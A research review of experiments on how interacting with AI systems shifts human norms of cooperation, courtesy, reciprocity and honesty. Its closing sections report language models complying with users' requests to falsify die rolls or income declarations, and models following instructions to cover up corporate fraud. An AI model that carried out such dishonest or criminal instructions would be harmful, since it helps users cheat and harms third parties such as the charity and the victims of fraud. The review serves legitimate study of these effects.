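These percentages are only illustrative, because they assume a starting point of 50 per cent. The odds ratios come from a model that gives every participant a separate baseline, so they describe the change for one person at a given baseline. The average change across a varied group is usually smaller, because some people nearly always or nearly never cooperate, and their percentages change little. The benefit of tit for tat also shrank from round to round, so no single percentage describes all ten rounds. The model also held constant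 how much each participant had cooperated in the first ten rounds, which the first partner had already influenced, so the ratios leave out any part of the effect that ran through the participant's own earlier conduct.

### What happens without a first partner

A more serious objection is that every participant had a first partner, so Harrell and Traeger cannot tell whether bots lower cooperation or human partners raise it. If people who went straight to the second game cooperated 50 per cent of the time, the bot in the illustration would have lowered cooperation by 7 percentage points. If they cooperated 43 per cent of the time, the bot would have had no effect, and the supposed human would have raised cooperation by 7 points.

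When a shop replaces a cashier with a machine, customers lose an encounter with a person, so they become less cooperative whether bots lower cooperation or dealing with people raises it. But someone who consults a bot late at night, when she would otherwise have dealt with nobody, becomes less cooperative only if bots themselves lower cooperation.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared talking to a chatbot with a nonsocial activity. For at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, some of the 183 participants chatted with the companion chatbot Replika and others played word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. This is some evidence against a general harm from talking to machines, but a sample of that size can miss a modest effect, and questionnaires about people's own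 social lives don't measure how they treat strangers. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships, whether good or bad. They may have already differed from the other participants, since those who wanted company more also saw the chatbot as more humanlike.

It is also unclear which part of a norm the spillover changed, if any. Participants who met a bot that always defected learned nothing from it about how people behave, yet they later cooperated less with a person. They may have treated the bot as a sample of the partners they could expect, which would be a change in their empirical expectations. Or they may have learned from ten rounds of losing that cooperating in this game leads to losses. Harrell and Traeger did not ask participants what they expected the new partner to do, so the results fit both explanations.

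### Letting a human wrongdoer off

Norms of fairness survive partly because people will give up something of their own to punish someone who treats others unfairly, even when they weren't harmed themselves. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,425 people that tested whether unfair treatment by an AI weakens this willingness. In the first game, participants had to accept an unfair allocation from either an AI or a human. In the second, they decided how to allocate resources and could give up some of their own to punish a different human who had behaved selfishly.

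| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after its release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The later experiments added a fair player to the second game, which probably explains why so many more people chose to punish. In experiment 3, the initial unfairness was about time and the second game was played for real money, so the effect does not require the two situations to be similar. The effect was also about the same size in experiments 2a and 2b, although people had become far more familiar with AI between the two.

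Zhang and colleagues explain the gap through blame. People blamed the AI less than the human for the same unfair allocation, and people who assigned less blame had less desire to punish injustice afterwards. The researchers describe the result as AI-induced indifference. But their explanation fits another description equally well, in which being cheated by a person makes people angry and they take the anger out on the next selfish person they meet. Every participant had been treated unfairly, so the experiments don't show how often people punish when nobody has wronged them. If that rate is about 64 per cent in experiment 3, dealing with the AI did not change how often people punished.

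Either way, fewer selfish people are punished when AI systems take over unfair decisions that humans used to make. That could weaken a norm among people who comply mainly because they fear punishment. But participants may only have cared less about punishing selfishness, without thinking it more acceptable. Ratings like those used by Krupka and Weber could distinguish between these possibilities.

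### Judging a stranger's work

The effect can extend beyond games with money. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) asked 1,261 people in two preregistered studies to spend two and a half minutes working with a partner to invent a funny caption for a photograph. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but the researchers presented it either as an AI or as a person called Alex. Each participant then rated, from 1 to 10, a caption supposedly written by another participant, Taylor: "Im bearly full!"

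People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower marks, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.24 in both studies. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the "Alex" group would give a higher mark than a random member of the AI group about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. In the second study, participants also gave a rating that Taylor would never see, and the gap was almost as large (0.21), so the "Alex" group wasn't giving higher marks only because Taylor would see them.

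Tey and colleagues could also rule out a concern raised by the first cooperation experiment, because the two groups were equally likely to think that Taylor was a bot. In the conversations, people were more demanding towards the supposed AI, treated it more as a tool and expressed less warmth, though they were no less polite. The researchers believe that this demanding attitude carried over to Taylor, but their analysis of the conversations was only exploratory, and they did not assign anyone to be demanding. Working with "Alex" may instead have put people in a generous mood. Everyone also judged the same caption, a weak joke with a missing apostrophe, so the finding depends on how people reacted to that one caption.

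In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) instructed people with supervisory jobs to praise ChatGPT, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral while working on two tasks. The participants then replied to an email from an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten an important product test. People who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile replies than people who had praised it, with average hostility ratings of 2.08 and 1.21.

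This is more direct evidence that a manner of speaking can carry over from a machine to a person, although it comes from only 151 emails. Bernays and colleagues report differences only between the emails of participants who blamed ChatGPT and those of participants who praised it. They report no difference between the neutral group and either of the others, so praising ChatGPT may have softened the emails as much as blaming it hardened them. The participants who blamed ChatGPT had also just followed an instruction to be harsh, which some may have taken as a hint about how to write the email.

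Participants in these studies judged or wrote to the next person without waiting. Tey and colleagues suggest that a "cool down" period might help if the effect is short-lived, but they did not test how long the effect lasts.

### Seeing people as less human

The effects described so far arise because people treat agents as less than human. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, studied a danger that arises when machines seem to have feelings. Their explanation is based on how examples change people's view of a category. An ordinary example pulls that view towards itself, while an extreme one pushes it away. If a machine seems emotional enough, people count it as something like a person. But they still think it has less of a mind than a human does, so including it lowers their view of what humans are like.

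In the first of five studies, 195 people watched a video of the robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were then more supportive of replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsules and tracking their movements with wristbands. Their average support was 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 among those who saw the parkour video.

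The second study, with 451 people, tested the explanation by looking for the contrast. Some participants read that the robot could also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. On a seven-point scale on which higher scores mean seeing people as less human, the results reversed:

| Description of the robot | After the dancing video | After the parkour video |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
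| Superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

A robot that danced but was plainly not human made people seem more human. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people dehumanise others because advanced machines make them feel inferior, since the superhuman robot should then have caused the most dehumanisation. In the third study, a program that responded to emotions lowered people's view of humans, while a program for medical diagnosis, which seemed clever but unfeeling, had no significant effect.

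Two further studies measured choices with real consequences. After reading an article that described AI as emotionally gifted, 65 per cent of participants chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one, even though they had just read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses. Of those whose article stressed AI's emotional limits, 52 per cent did. In the last study, participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. Of those who had read about an emotionally sensitive virtual assistant, 37 per cent donated it, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read about one that only summarised the customer's details.

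The evidence for the steps in between is less convincing. In these last two studies, participants rated both AI and a person on a scale from "pure object" to fully developed human, using a slider that started in the middle. After reading about emotional AI, they rated the machine higher and the person lower, so both ratings shifted towards the slider's starting point. The same shift would occur if participants had only become less sure of their answers. Such uncertainty cannot explain the donations or the reversal in the second study, but several of the main differences are only just statistically significant.

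The baseline is again in question, because the article on AI's limits told readers that machines lack "intrinsic human empathy", which may have raised their opinion of people. Most participants in these studies also only watched or read about a machine, and receiving sympathy from a chatbot could have a different effect. *Spillover of Empathy* (Che, Fan and Meng 2026), a trial registered in May 2026, has people talk to a more or less empathic chatbot for ten minutes and then say how many minutes they would spend helping a stranger. Its control group talks to a chatbot about a neutral topic, so the trial can show the effect of the chatbot's empathy but not the effect of talking to a machine.

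The findings on empathy have conflicting implications for designers. Harrell and Traeger think that more humanlike robots might attract more empathy and so do less harm to later cooperation. In Kim and McGill's experiments, machines that seemed emotional led people to think less of humans. Both could be right, since a bot in a game and an article about a therapy program may affect people differently. Nobody has compared the two effects in one experiment.

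### Norm leakage

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, group these findings under the term norm leakage, meaning that communication habits people acquire with AI carry over into how they talk to and judge each other. An older theory holds that people apply the manners they learned among humans to computers. Gu and colleagues propose that the influence now also runs the other way. A chatbot answers a curt command as readily as a courteous request, so users drop the politeness to save effort. They repeat this style many times a day in exchanges that resemble human conversation, and habits transfer more easily between settings that seem alike. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm users more than is warranted, would strengthen the habit because users meet so little resistance.

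Gu and colleagues cite earlier research for the premise that people are blunter with chatbots than with each other. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) provides only indirect evidence on this. Shao, Zhao and colleagues used an automated system to classify 249,834 real conversations with the chatbot Claude. Most users stated vague, high-level goals, and 41 per cent asked for the whole output at once instead of dividing the task into steps. That fits the picture of people handing tasks to a machine, but people can do that courteously, and the figures do not show how the same users write to colleagues.

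Gu and colleagues rely on all four lines of research described above as evidence for the carry-over, but they acknowledge that these may involve partly different processes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments the machine mistreated the participant, not the reverse, and most of Kim and McGill's participants had no conversation with a machine. The caption experiment is the closest match to the hypothesis, and there people who thought they were talking to an AI were more demanding but no less polite. None of the four lines of research covered repeated use, although the hypothesis is about habits that build up over time.

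Gu and colleagues concede much of this, and say that nobody knows how large or lasting the effects are outside the laboratory, or which users are most susceptible. Some people may be curt with machines but not with other people, particularly those they are close to, and others may even practise patience on a chatbot. Messaging apps were already encouraging brevity, so a general decline in courtesy would not by itself suggest that AI was the cause. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) likewise treats it as an open question whether people's behaviour towards AI assistants affects how they treat others in real life.

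On this account, a habit of curtness is the first thing to carry over from agents to other people. If the habit became widespread, people might eventually expect and accept curtness from one another, which would change the norm of courtesy itself, but none of the experiments measured what people expect or accept.

As a precaution, Gu and colleagues want assistants to set polite limits. An assistant would stay neutral rather than servile when a user is blunt, answer demeaning requests calmly but firmly, and say when a request is uncivil. It would be respectful without flattering, and would make clear that it is a machine, especially when handing a customer over to a human employee. They insist that the purpose is to protect people's habits towards each other, since an AI system cannot take offence.

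The reversal in Kim and McGill's second study gives some support to the advice about marking the boundary between machines and people, but it also suggests a problem with the other advice. An assistant that objects to an insult may seem more like someone with feelings, and machines that seemed to have feelings were the ones that lowered people's view of humans. Gu and colleagues accept that their remedies could have unintended effects. They propose giving some users a deferential model and others one that maintains its limits, and tracking how each group treats other people.

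## How automatic assistance can remove the need to give way

When a shop installs automatic doors, its customers stop holding the door for each other because nobody needs it held any more. They have not copied the door, and they need not have become less considerate. Under Bicchieri's definition the norm may well survive, because the same customers might still hold a heavy door in another building. But people who no longer see each other follow a norm have less reason to expect it of each other, and they may find it hard to start again.

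Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied this possibility in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, where drivers meet head-on and have to settle who gives way.

### Why taking turns stops paying

Game theorists call the drivers' problem the game of chicken. Two cars approach each other on a single-lane road, and each driver can go straight or swerve. Suppose an unobstructed drive has a payoff of *b* = 10, swerving by hand reduces that payoff by *c* = 4, and a crash gives both drivers 0. Now add automatic steering, which swerves at the last moment if the driver hasn't. An automatic swerve reduces the payoff by *c\** = 3. The table shows one driver's payoff.

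| | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight, without assistance | 0 | 10 |
| You go straight, with automatic steering | 7 | 10 |
| You swerve by hand | 6 | 6 |

Without assistance, a driver does best to swerve if the other goes straight, earning 6 instead of 0, and to go straight if the other swerves. Each driver therefore has to guess what the other will do. Two drivers who meet repeatedly can solve the problem by taking turns, which earns each of them 8 on average. A driver who knows it is the other's turn to go straight earns more by swerving, so the norm requires no self-denial and only has to establish whose turn it is.

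With automatic steering, each driver does best by going straight, which earns 7 instead of 6 if the other driver also goes straight and 10 instead of 6 if the other gives way. Two drivers could still average 8 each, rather than 7, by taking turns to give way. But whoever gives way now loses 1 so that the other can gain 3, and has to trust the other to return the favour. A norm that previously only coordinated the drivers would now have to get them to act against their immediate interest.

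In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player more than mutual defection. Shirado and colleagues describe the new game as a prisoner's dilemma, but if swerving counts as cooperation, two cooperators get 6 each and two defectors get 7 each. Mutual defection gives more whenever the automatic swerve reduces a player's payoff less than the manual one, because *b* − *c\** is then greater than *b* − *c*. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma only over several rounds, with turn-taking as the cooperative strategy.

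Even then, drivers lose by giving up turn-taking only if *c\** is more than half of *c*, because taking turns gives each driver an average payoff of *b* − *c*/2. If the automatic swerve reduced a driver's payoff by 1 instead of 3, both drivers would get 9 by going straight every time and would be better off without the norm.

### Three hundred drivers and their robot cars

The researchers had 150 pairs of people in the United States drive small robot cars over the internet. Each driver watched the road through a camera on the car. Each pair played ten rounds. In each round, a driver's bonus started at $1.50 and shrank until the car reached its goal, and a driver who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got no bonus. Leaving the road cut the car's speed by 75 per cent.

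In the main experiment, with 120 pairs, some cars only gave a warning when they came close to an obstacle. Others also braked once, leaving the driver to decide what to do next, swerved automatically, or did both. Half the pairs could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", while facing each other. The table shows the share of rounds that were part of a sequence in which one driver gave way and then the other did.

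| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None (manual driving) | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Braking had no significant effect on turn-taking, but it made one-sided concessions more common. Without messages, these concessions rose from 34.6 to 48.6 per cent of rounds.

Some apparent turn-taking may be coincidence. If manual drivers without messages had each given way equally often and at random, about 10 per cent of rounds would have looked like turn-taking, more than the 5.3 per cent observed. The zero for automatic steering is also hard to interpret, because without messages only 4.7 per cent of those rounds (about 7 in 150) had a one-sided concession, so drivers hardly ever received a favour they could return.

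Few drivers with automatic steering swerved early to give way, because they drove faster and left the swerving to the car. They left it to the car in 88.3 per cent of cases without messages and 71.0 per cent with them. When someone did swerve early, the other car was often too close to benefit. Messages failed for a similar reason. Drivers with automatic steering sent one 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for manual drivers, and the other car had often already passed.

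The drivers with automatic steering still earned more than those without assistance. Among pairs with messages, the averages were 65.4 and 55.8 cents a round. Drivers with automatic steering even earned more than the manual drivers who took turns, so the loss in the worked example, 7 instead of 8, didn't leave anyone worse off than under manual driving. They might have earned still more by taking turns at their higher speed, but none did.

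Shirado and colleagues call the difference in earnings a 14.7 per cent "surcharge" that manual drivers paid for the opportunity to reciprocate. But the researchers assigned the cars at random, so the figure doesn't show that anyone valued the opportunity at that price.

It is also unclear whether assistance made people self-centred, because people who stop swerving once the danger has gone may care about others as much as before. From the cars' paths, the researchers calculated how much each driver's conduct benefited the other driver. They classed 13.6 per cent of manual driving as purely self-interested, compared with 79.3 per cent of driving with automatic steering, and interpret this as a change in people's social values. In the manual game, however, swerving for someone who is going straight is also the selfish choice, since it earns 6 instead of 0.

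A follow-up paper, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), compared manual driving with automatic steering in virtual cars. Manual drivers took turns in 15.3 per cent of rounds without messages and 17.3 per cent with them, while drivers with automatic steering never took turns. The paper also covers robot cars, but those figures match the earlier study's so closely that they probably come from the same sessions. The clearly new evidence is therefore 60 pairs, half of them with automatic steering.

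One driver with automatic steering wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver". A manual driver who had taken turns with the other driver wrote, "I am courteous in real life." This driver seems to have applied a norm from ordinary driving. The first driver may have had the same norm but seen no occasion to apply it.

### After the steering is switched off

If drivers respond only to payoffs, they should start giving way again once the assistance stops. Shirado and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the remaining 30 pairs, all of whom could send messages. In 15 pairs, the steering assistance started after the fifth round, and one-sided concessions soon became much rarer. In the other 15, it stopped after the fifth round. Concessions then did not rise significantly above the level they projected for pairs who kept the assistance (P = 0.826). The researchers conclude that the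 effect persists and that people may need time and effort to rebuild their tacit agreements.

This is weak evidence of persistence. A P value of 0.826 means only that a difference at least as large as the one observed would be common if switching off the steering changed nothing. The researchers had only 75 rounds after the switch, and rounds played by the same pair are not independent, so they could easily have missed a partial recovery. Showing persistence would require an estimate precise enough to rule out any recovery that matters, much as Mutzner and colleagues did for the effect of labelling a player as an AI. The result does count against an immediate and complete return to manual habits, because 15 pairs were enough to detect the drop when the steering came on.

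Another limitation is that pairs who began with automatic steering had never taken turns with each other, so they had no shared practice to recover. They had also spent five rounds learning that their particular partner kept going straight. Even if the lack of recovery were firmly established, it could reflect what the two people expected of each other rather than what they expected of drivers in general. A stronger test would let pairs establish turn-taking first, then add the steering and remove it, and finally give each driver a new partner.

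Christakis (2023) overstated the experiment's findings in his *Economist* article, *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*. He wrote that automatic steering and braking both eroded reciprocity, and that crashes became more frequent when people later drove without assistance. According to the research paper, automatic braking encouraged concessions, and pairs showed no meaningful change in behaviour once automatic steering was off.

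### Supporting a decision or replacing it

Shirado and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two systems to who makes the decision. Automatic braking supports drivers' judgement by giving them more time and leaving the choice to them, whereas automatic steering makes the choice for them. On this account, people who hand over the decision stop seeing the encounter as a shared problem. In slides for a talk, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) describes the outcome as successful coordination between people who have no willingness to coordinate.

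However, the two systems also differ in their payoffs, because steering removes the risk of a head-on crash and braking doesn't. The researchers included cars with both systems partly to separate these explanations. Those cars stopped, slowed down and only then swerved, so an automatic swerve earned less than a manual one. If *c\** is 5 in the worked example, the best reply to a driver who goes straight is again to swerve, for 6 instead of 5, and taking turns still earns 8. Yet when drivers could send messages, those in cars with both systems took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 24.7 per cent under manual driving. This is the best evidence that steering affects drivers in some way beyond making selfishness profitable.

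It doesn't settle the matter, because the worst a stubborn driver risks in this condition is ending up with 5 rather than nothing. If neither driver can predict the other, then in the game-theoretic equilibrium each goes straight just often enough to leave the other indifferent between going straight and giving way, which is 40 per cent of the time without assistance and 80 per cent if *c\** is 5. Payoffs alone could therefore make drivers less accommodating even where taking turns still earns the most. However, drivers with both systems often did give way. They rarely alternated, perhaps because they sent fewer than half as many messages as manual drivers.

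A cleaner experiment would keep the payoffs fixed and vary only who decides.

### Assistants that bargain and write messages

Language-model assistants make such a comparison easier because the same model can advise a person or act in her place. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played one game with an adviser that recommended moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that moved for the player and could not be overruled. Players could also ignore the assistant and make their own move.

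In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate was associated with an increase of 8.4 percentage points, while the adviser and the coach made little difference. The evidence for the delegate is only suggestive, since its P value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups without AI were also not part of the same random assignment. Still, 44 per cent of players would choose the adviser for another game, compared with 19 per cent for the delegate.

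Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to people changing or ignoring good advice and going back to cautious trades, such as one chip for one. Earlier researchers had linked such trades to a norm of fairness. The delegate bypassed that norm, and groups seem to have earned more as a result. This resembles the driving experiment, where replacing people's decisions also raised their earnings. But Zhu and colleagues measured gains from trade, not reciprocity, and nobody played without an assistant afterwards, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people who had used the delegate came to expect less fairness from each other.

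Help with writing seems to support users rather than replace them, because they decide what to send, but it can still divide people. In *Relational AI*, Claggett, Kraut and Shirado (2025) gave 482 people suggested messages for a conversation with someone who shared or opposed their views, then had them play a cooperation game. Suggestions based on the user's own views and style widened the gap between cooperation with like-minded partners and cooperation with opponents. Suggestions that also took the relationship with the partner into account raised cooperation with opponents to the level seen among the like-minded. Because users had the final say in both cases, the distinction between supporting and replacing them cannot explain the difference, which depended on whether the suggestions took account of the partner.

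People may also use a supporting tool as if it were a replacement. *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) reports on political group chats with 557 participants, some of whom received suggested messages that they could edit before sending. These users sent 96.3 per cent of the suggestions they used unchanged, and they wrote about 24 per cent fewer messages of their own than people without assistance. Formally, they made every decision, but when the suggestions took account of the other members' views, even the messages that people wrote themselves were more positive in tone, and groups became more mixed in opinion. Users may have picked up the tone of the suggestions, or they may have been answering friendlier messages in kind.

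Other experiments have had mixed results. In a Princeton thesis, *Just You, Me, and ChatGPT*, a language model edited the messages that players exchanged before a game. The editing lowered payoffs in trust games but had no overall effect in coordination games. Kosch, Fernandes and colleagues gave some players AI assistance in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma, and found no significant change in overall cooperation.

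When an AI makes a decision in someone's place, it also affects the person on the other side, who never asked for assistance. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Dvorak and colleagues, reports that when ChatGPT decided for one player in their experiment, the other player's reaction cut expected payoffs by 6 per cent. Resentment of the partner's choice to delegate is unlikely to be the main reason, because participants treated ChatGPT about as generously when their partner had chosen it as when the experimenters had assigned it at random.

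The same could happen with scheduling, though no experiment seems to have tested this. Colleagues in distant time zones often take turns accepting an inconvenient hour for a call. If their AI assistants arrange the calls, the colleagues may no longer notice who gave way last time, and neither would have a favour to return.

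## How agents affect lying and cheating

Handing a decision to a machine can also make it easier to profit from a lie. Take a salesman who claims for more miles than he drove. A chatbot may have advised him to round up, which could change his view of what other people do or accept. An assistant may have filled in the claim after he told it to get back as much as possible, so he never had to state the false figure himself. Or he may have typed the false figure into an online form that replaced the clerk he used to deal with, so he never had to tell it to a person.

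### Advice to lie

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues gave advice to people who were about to report a private die roll. Each reported point was worth £0.50, so a six was worth £3, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants. They first had 367 other people write advice, offering some a bonus if a reader reported honestly and others a bonus if a reader reported a six. They then trained GPT-J, a small open language model, on these texts and had it write both kinds of advice. The table shows what readers reported when they did not know whether a person or an AI had written their advice.

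| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from the AI | 4.01 | 21.9% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.93 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest, from the AI | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.59 | 38.9% |
| Expected if nobody lied | 3.50 | 16.7% |

Leib and colleagues describe the effect of the AI's dishonest advice as a 15 per cent rise in the average report. That understates the change in lying, because honest reports alone would average about 3.5. The excess over 3.5 more than doubled, from 0.49 to 1.10. The number of sixes reported gives an estimate of how many people lied for the full amount. Assuming everyone who rolled a six reported it, about 5 per cent of people who rolled lower claimed a six when they had no advice, compared with about 19 per cent after the AI's dishonest advice. These estimates exclude people who lied by a smaller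 amount, such as by reporting a 2 as a 5.

Honest advice made no significant difference to how much people overstated their rolls. However, the confidence interval for the AI's honest advice runs from 0.28 points lower to 0.31 higher, and people without advice overstated their rolls by only 0.49 points on average. The data therefore don't rule out that the AI's advice cut overstatement by more than half.

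Telling other participants who had written their advice didn't protect them. After dishonest advice from an AI, those who were told reported 4.62 on average, compared with 4.60 among those who were not. Judging by the confidence interval, disclosure could have removed at most about 40 per cent of the advice's effect. Participants who were not told couldn't identify the source, guessing correctly 49.94 per cent of the time.

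Leib and colleagues also asked participants how common and how acceptable they thought over-reporting was, which is unusual in this field. Among participants who knew whether their advice came from an AI or a person, those who had read dishonest advice thought over-reporting was more common than those who had read honest advice did (76 against 67 on a scale from 0 to 100). They also thought it more appropriate (34 against 26) and more justifiable (41 against 28). These effects did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers. Taken at face value, the advice changed both of the beliefs that make up a norm, which are what people do and what is acceptable.

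However, participants answered these questions after reporting their rolls. Leib and colleagues caution that people may have lied first and then changed their opinion of lying to fit what they had done. The ratings also compare dishonest advice with honest advice, so part of the gap may come from honest advice making lies seem less acceptable. Even participants who read dishonest advice rated over-reporting well below the middle of the appropriateness scale. They seem to have found a reason to make an exception more than they changed their view of honesty.

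GPT-J dates from 2021, and a current assistant might argue more persuasively or refuse to recommend lying at all. The participants also hadn't asked for advice, whereas people who consult a chatbot about their expenses usually have.

### Asking for profit without asking for a lie

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, randomly assigned 597 people to report ten die rolls themselves or have a simple program report them. Those who used the program were given one of three ways to instruct it. Participants earned 1 cent per point reported. The die appeared on the participant's screen, so the researchers could see who lied.

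| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Own report | Entered the ten numbers | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

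To earn more with the rules, a participant had to write down, for instance, that a 1 should become a 6, whereas with the dial she only had to turn it towards profit. The program then set a target between 35, the true total of the ten rolls, and 60, the highest possible total, and changed randomly chosen rolls until the sum reached the target. The rolls were already fixed, so misreporting was the only way to raise the profit. She could have realised this with a moment's thought, but nothing on the dial made her think about it, and she didn't have to choose which rolls to falsify or enter a false number.

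According to Köbis and colleagues, this makes it easier for people to cheat without seeing themselves as dishonest or being seen that way by others. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Rahwan compares using the dial to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way. The vagueness also protects the user afterwards, because if the log contains only an instruction to maximise profit, nobody can tell from it whether she wanted the program to lie or hadn't considered how it would carry out the instruction.

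The steep fall in honesty may have another cause, though. Someone using the dial counted as honest only if she chose the single setting at the accuracy end. A person choosing at random would do that one time in seven, or 14 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Moving one step away from accuracy counted as partial cheating, though it was worth about 4 cents over ten rolls if the steps were evenly spaced. Many people also avoid the ends of any scale. The main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, but a preference for middle settings would raise those numbers too. So the experiment clearly shows that people cheat more with the dial than by hand, but not how much of the difference between the dial and the rules is due to deniability.

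Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues came closer to isolating deniability in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. They explained to some participants what the algorithm would do under each setting. These participants understood the explanation but cheated just as much. Changing the label "maximize profit" to "maximize cheating" substantially reduced dishonesty. Misunderstanding the controls therefore can't fully explain the cheating. The results suggest it wasn't the problem at all, since people who knew what the algorithm would do were still willing to use it as long as the interface didn't call it cheating.

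Köbis and colleagues repeated their comparison with 801 new people, but let those in the three delegation groups choose whether to delegate. Those who delegated were about as honest as the delegators in the first experiment. About half chose to delegate whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. People therefore don't appear to have sought out the cover that vaguer methods provide, though they used it when they had it.

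### Delegates that do as they are told

Most people now instruct an assistant in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote such instructions for the die-roll task, they said that about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules. They did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of people. Some neither asked for cheating nor ruled it out. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one who wrote, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

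Köbis and colleagues then passed the instructions to 975 people and to language models, and found a larger difference in how often each complied. The people earned 5 cents for each report that matched what the instructor wanted, so refusing to lie cost them money. About half refused when an instruction asked for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98 per cent of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions written for people with those written for machines, so the wording did not cause it.

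In a second task, cheating took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of what they declared as a "tax" to the Red Cross. One instruction read, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." In this task, people did want slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human delegates. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of income and human delegates to declare 85.0 per cent. Independent raters who read the instructions saw no such difference. The models carried out roughly 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human delegates fully complied with 25 to 40 per cent of fully dishonest instructions.

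More compliant agents can increase cheating even if people's intentions stay the same. In the die-roll task, 55 of the 390 participants asked the machine to cheat as much as possible. Between 14 and 22 of them would have had that request carried out at the human rates of compliance, compared with 54 at a rate of 98 per cent. An employer who needs a bookkeeper's help to hide income risks a refusal, and that risk restrains even employers who have no scruples. However, the human delegates in this experiment were anonymous strangers with a few cents at stake, and a bookkeeper who could lose her job might refuse less often.

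The researchers then tried to make the models refuse. They wrote three messages and placed each either in the system prompt, which a developer controls, or at the end of the user's instruction.

- The general message said that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity.
- The specific message said that inaccurate reporting of the die roll, or of income, is a form of dishonesty.
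- The prohibition said that the model was not permitted to misreport under any circumstances.

The prohibition at the end of the user's instruction worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, it was the only one of the six combinations that stopped GPT-4o, Claude and Llama from complying most of the time, though the older GPT-4 responded to all six. In the tax task, the other messages also produced mostly honest reports from every model except Llama when placed after the user's instruction. A user who wants to cheat will not add such a prohibition. A company could add one automatically, but it would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a prohibition for it.

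Companies may also have little reason to do so. In a supplementary experiment, participants chose a delegate after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. Köbis points out in the interview that an assistant that bends the rules for its users could win customers from one that doesn't.

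### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones differ widely in how often they cheat. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheated in nearly every trial. DeepSeek cheated in 78 per cent of trials when the other agent was silent, 98 per cent after a message from a dishonest agent and 45 per cent after a message from an honest one.

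A model that refuses to help with serious crimes may still help people tell small lies. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) placed 16 models in a company and instructed them to protect its profits, in a scenario that involved covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four that resisted, but in Köbis and colleagues' study it had falsified almost every die roll that participants asked it to.

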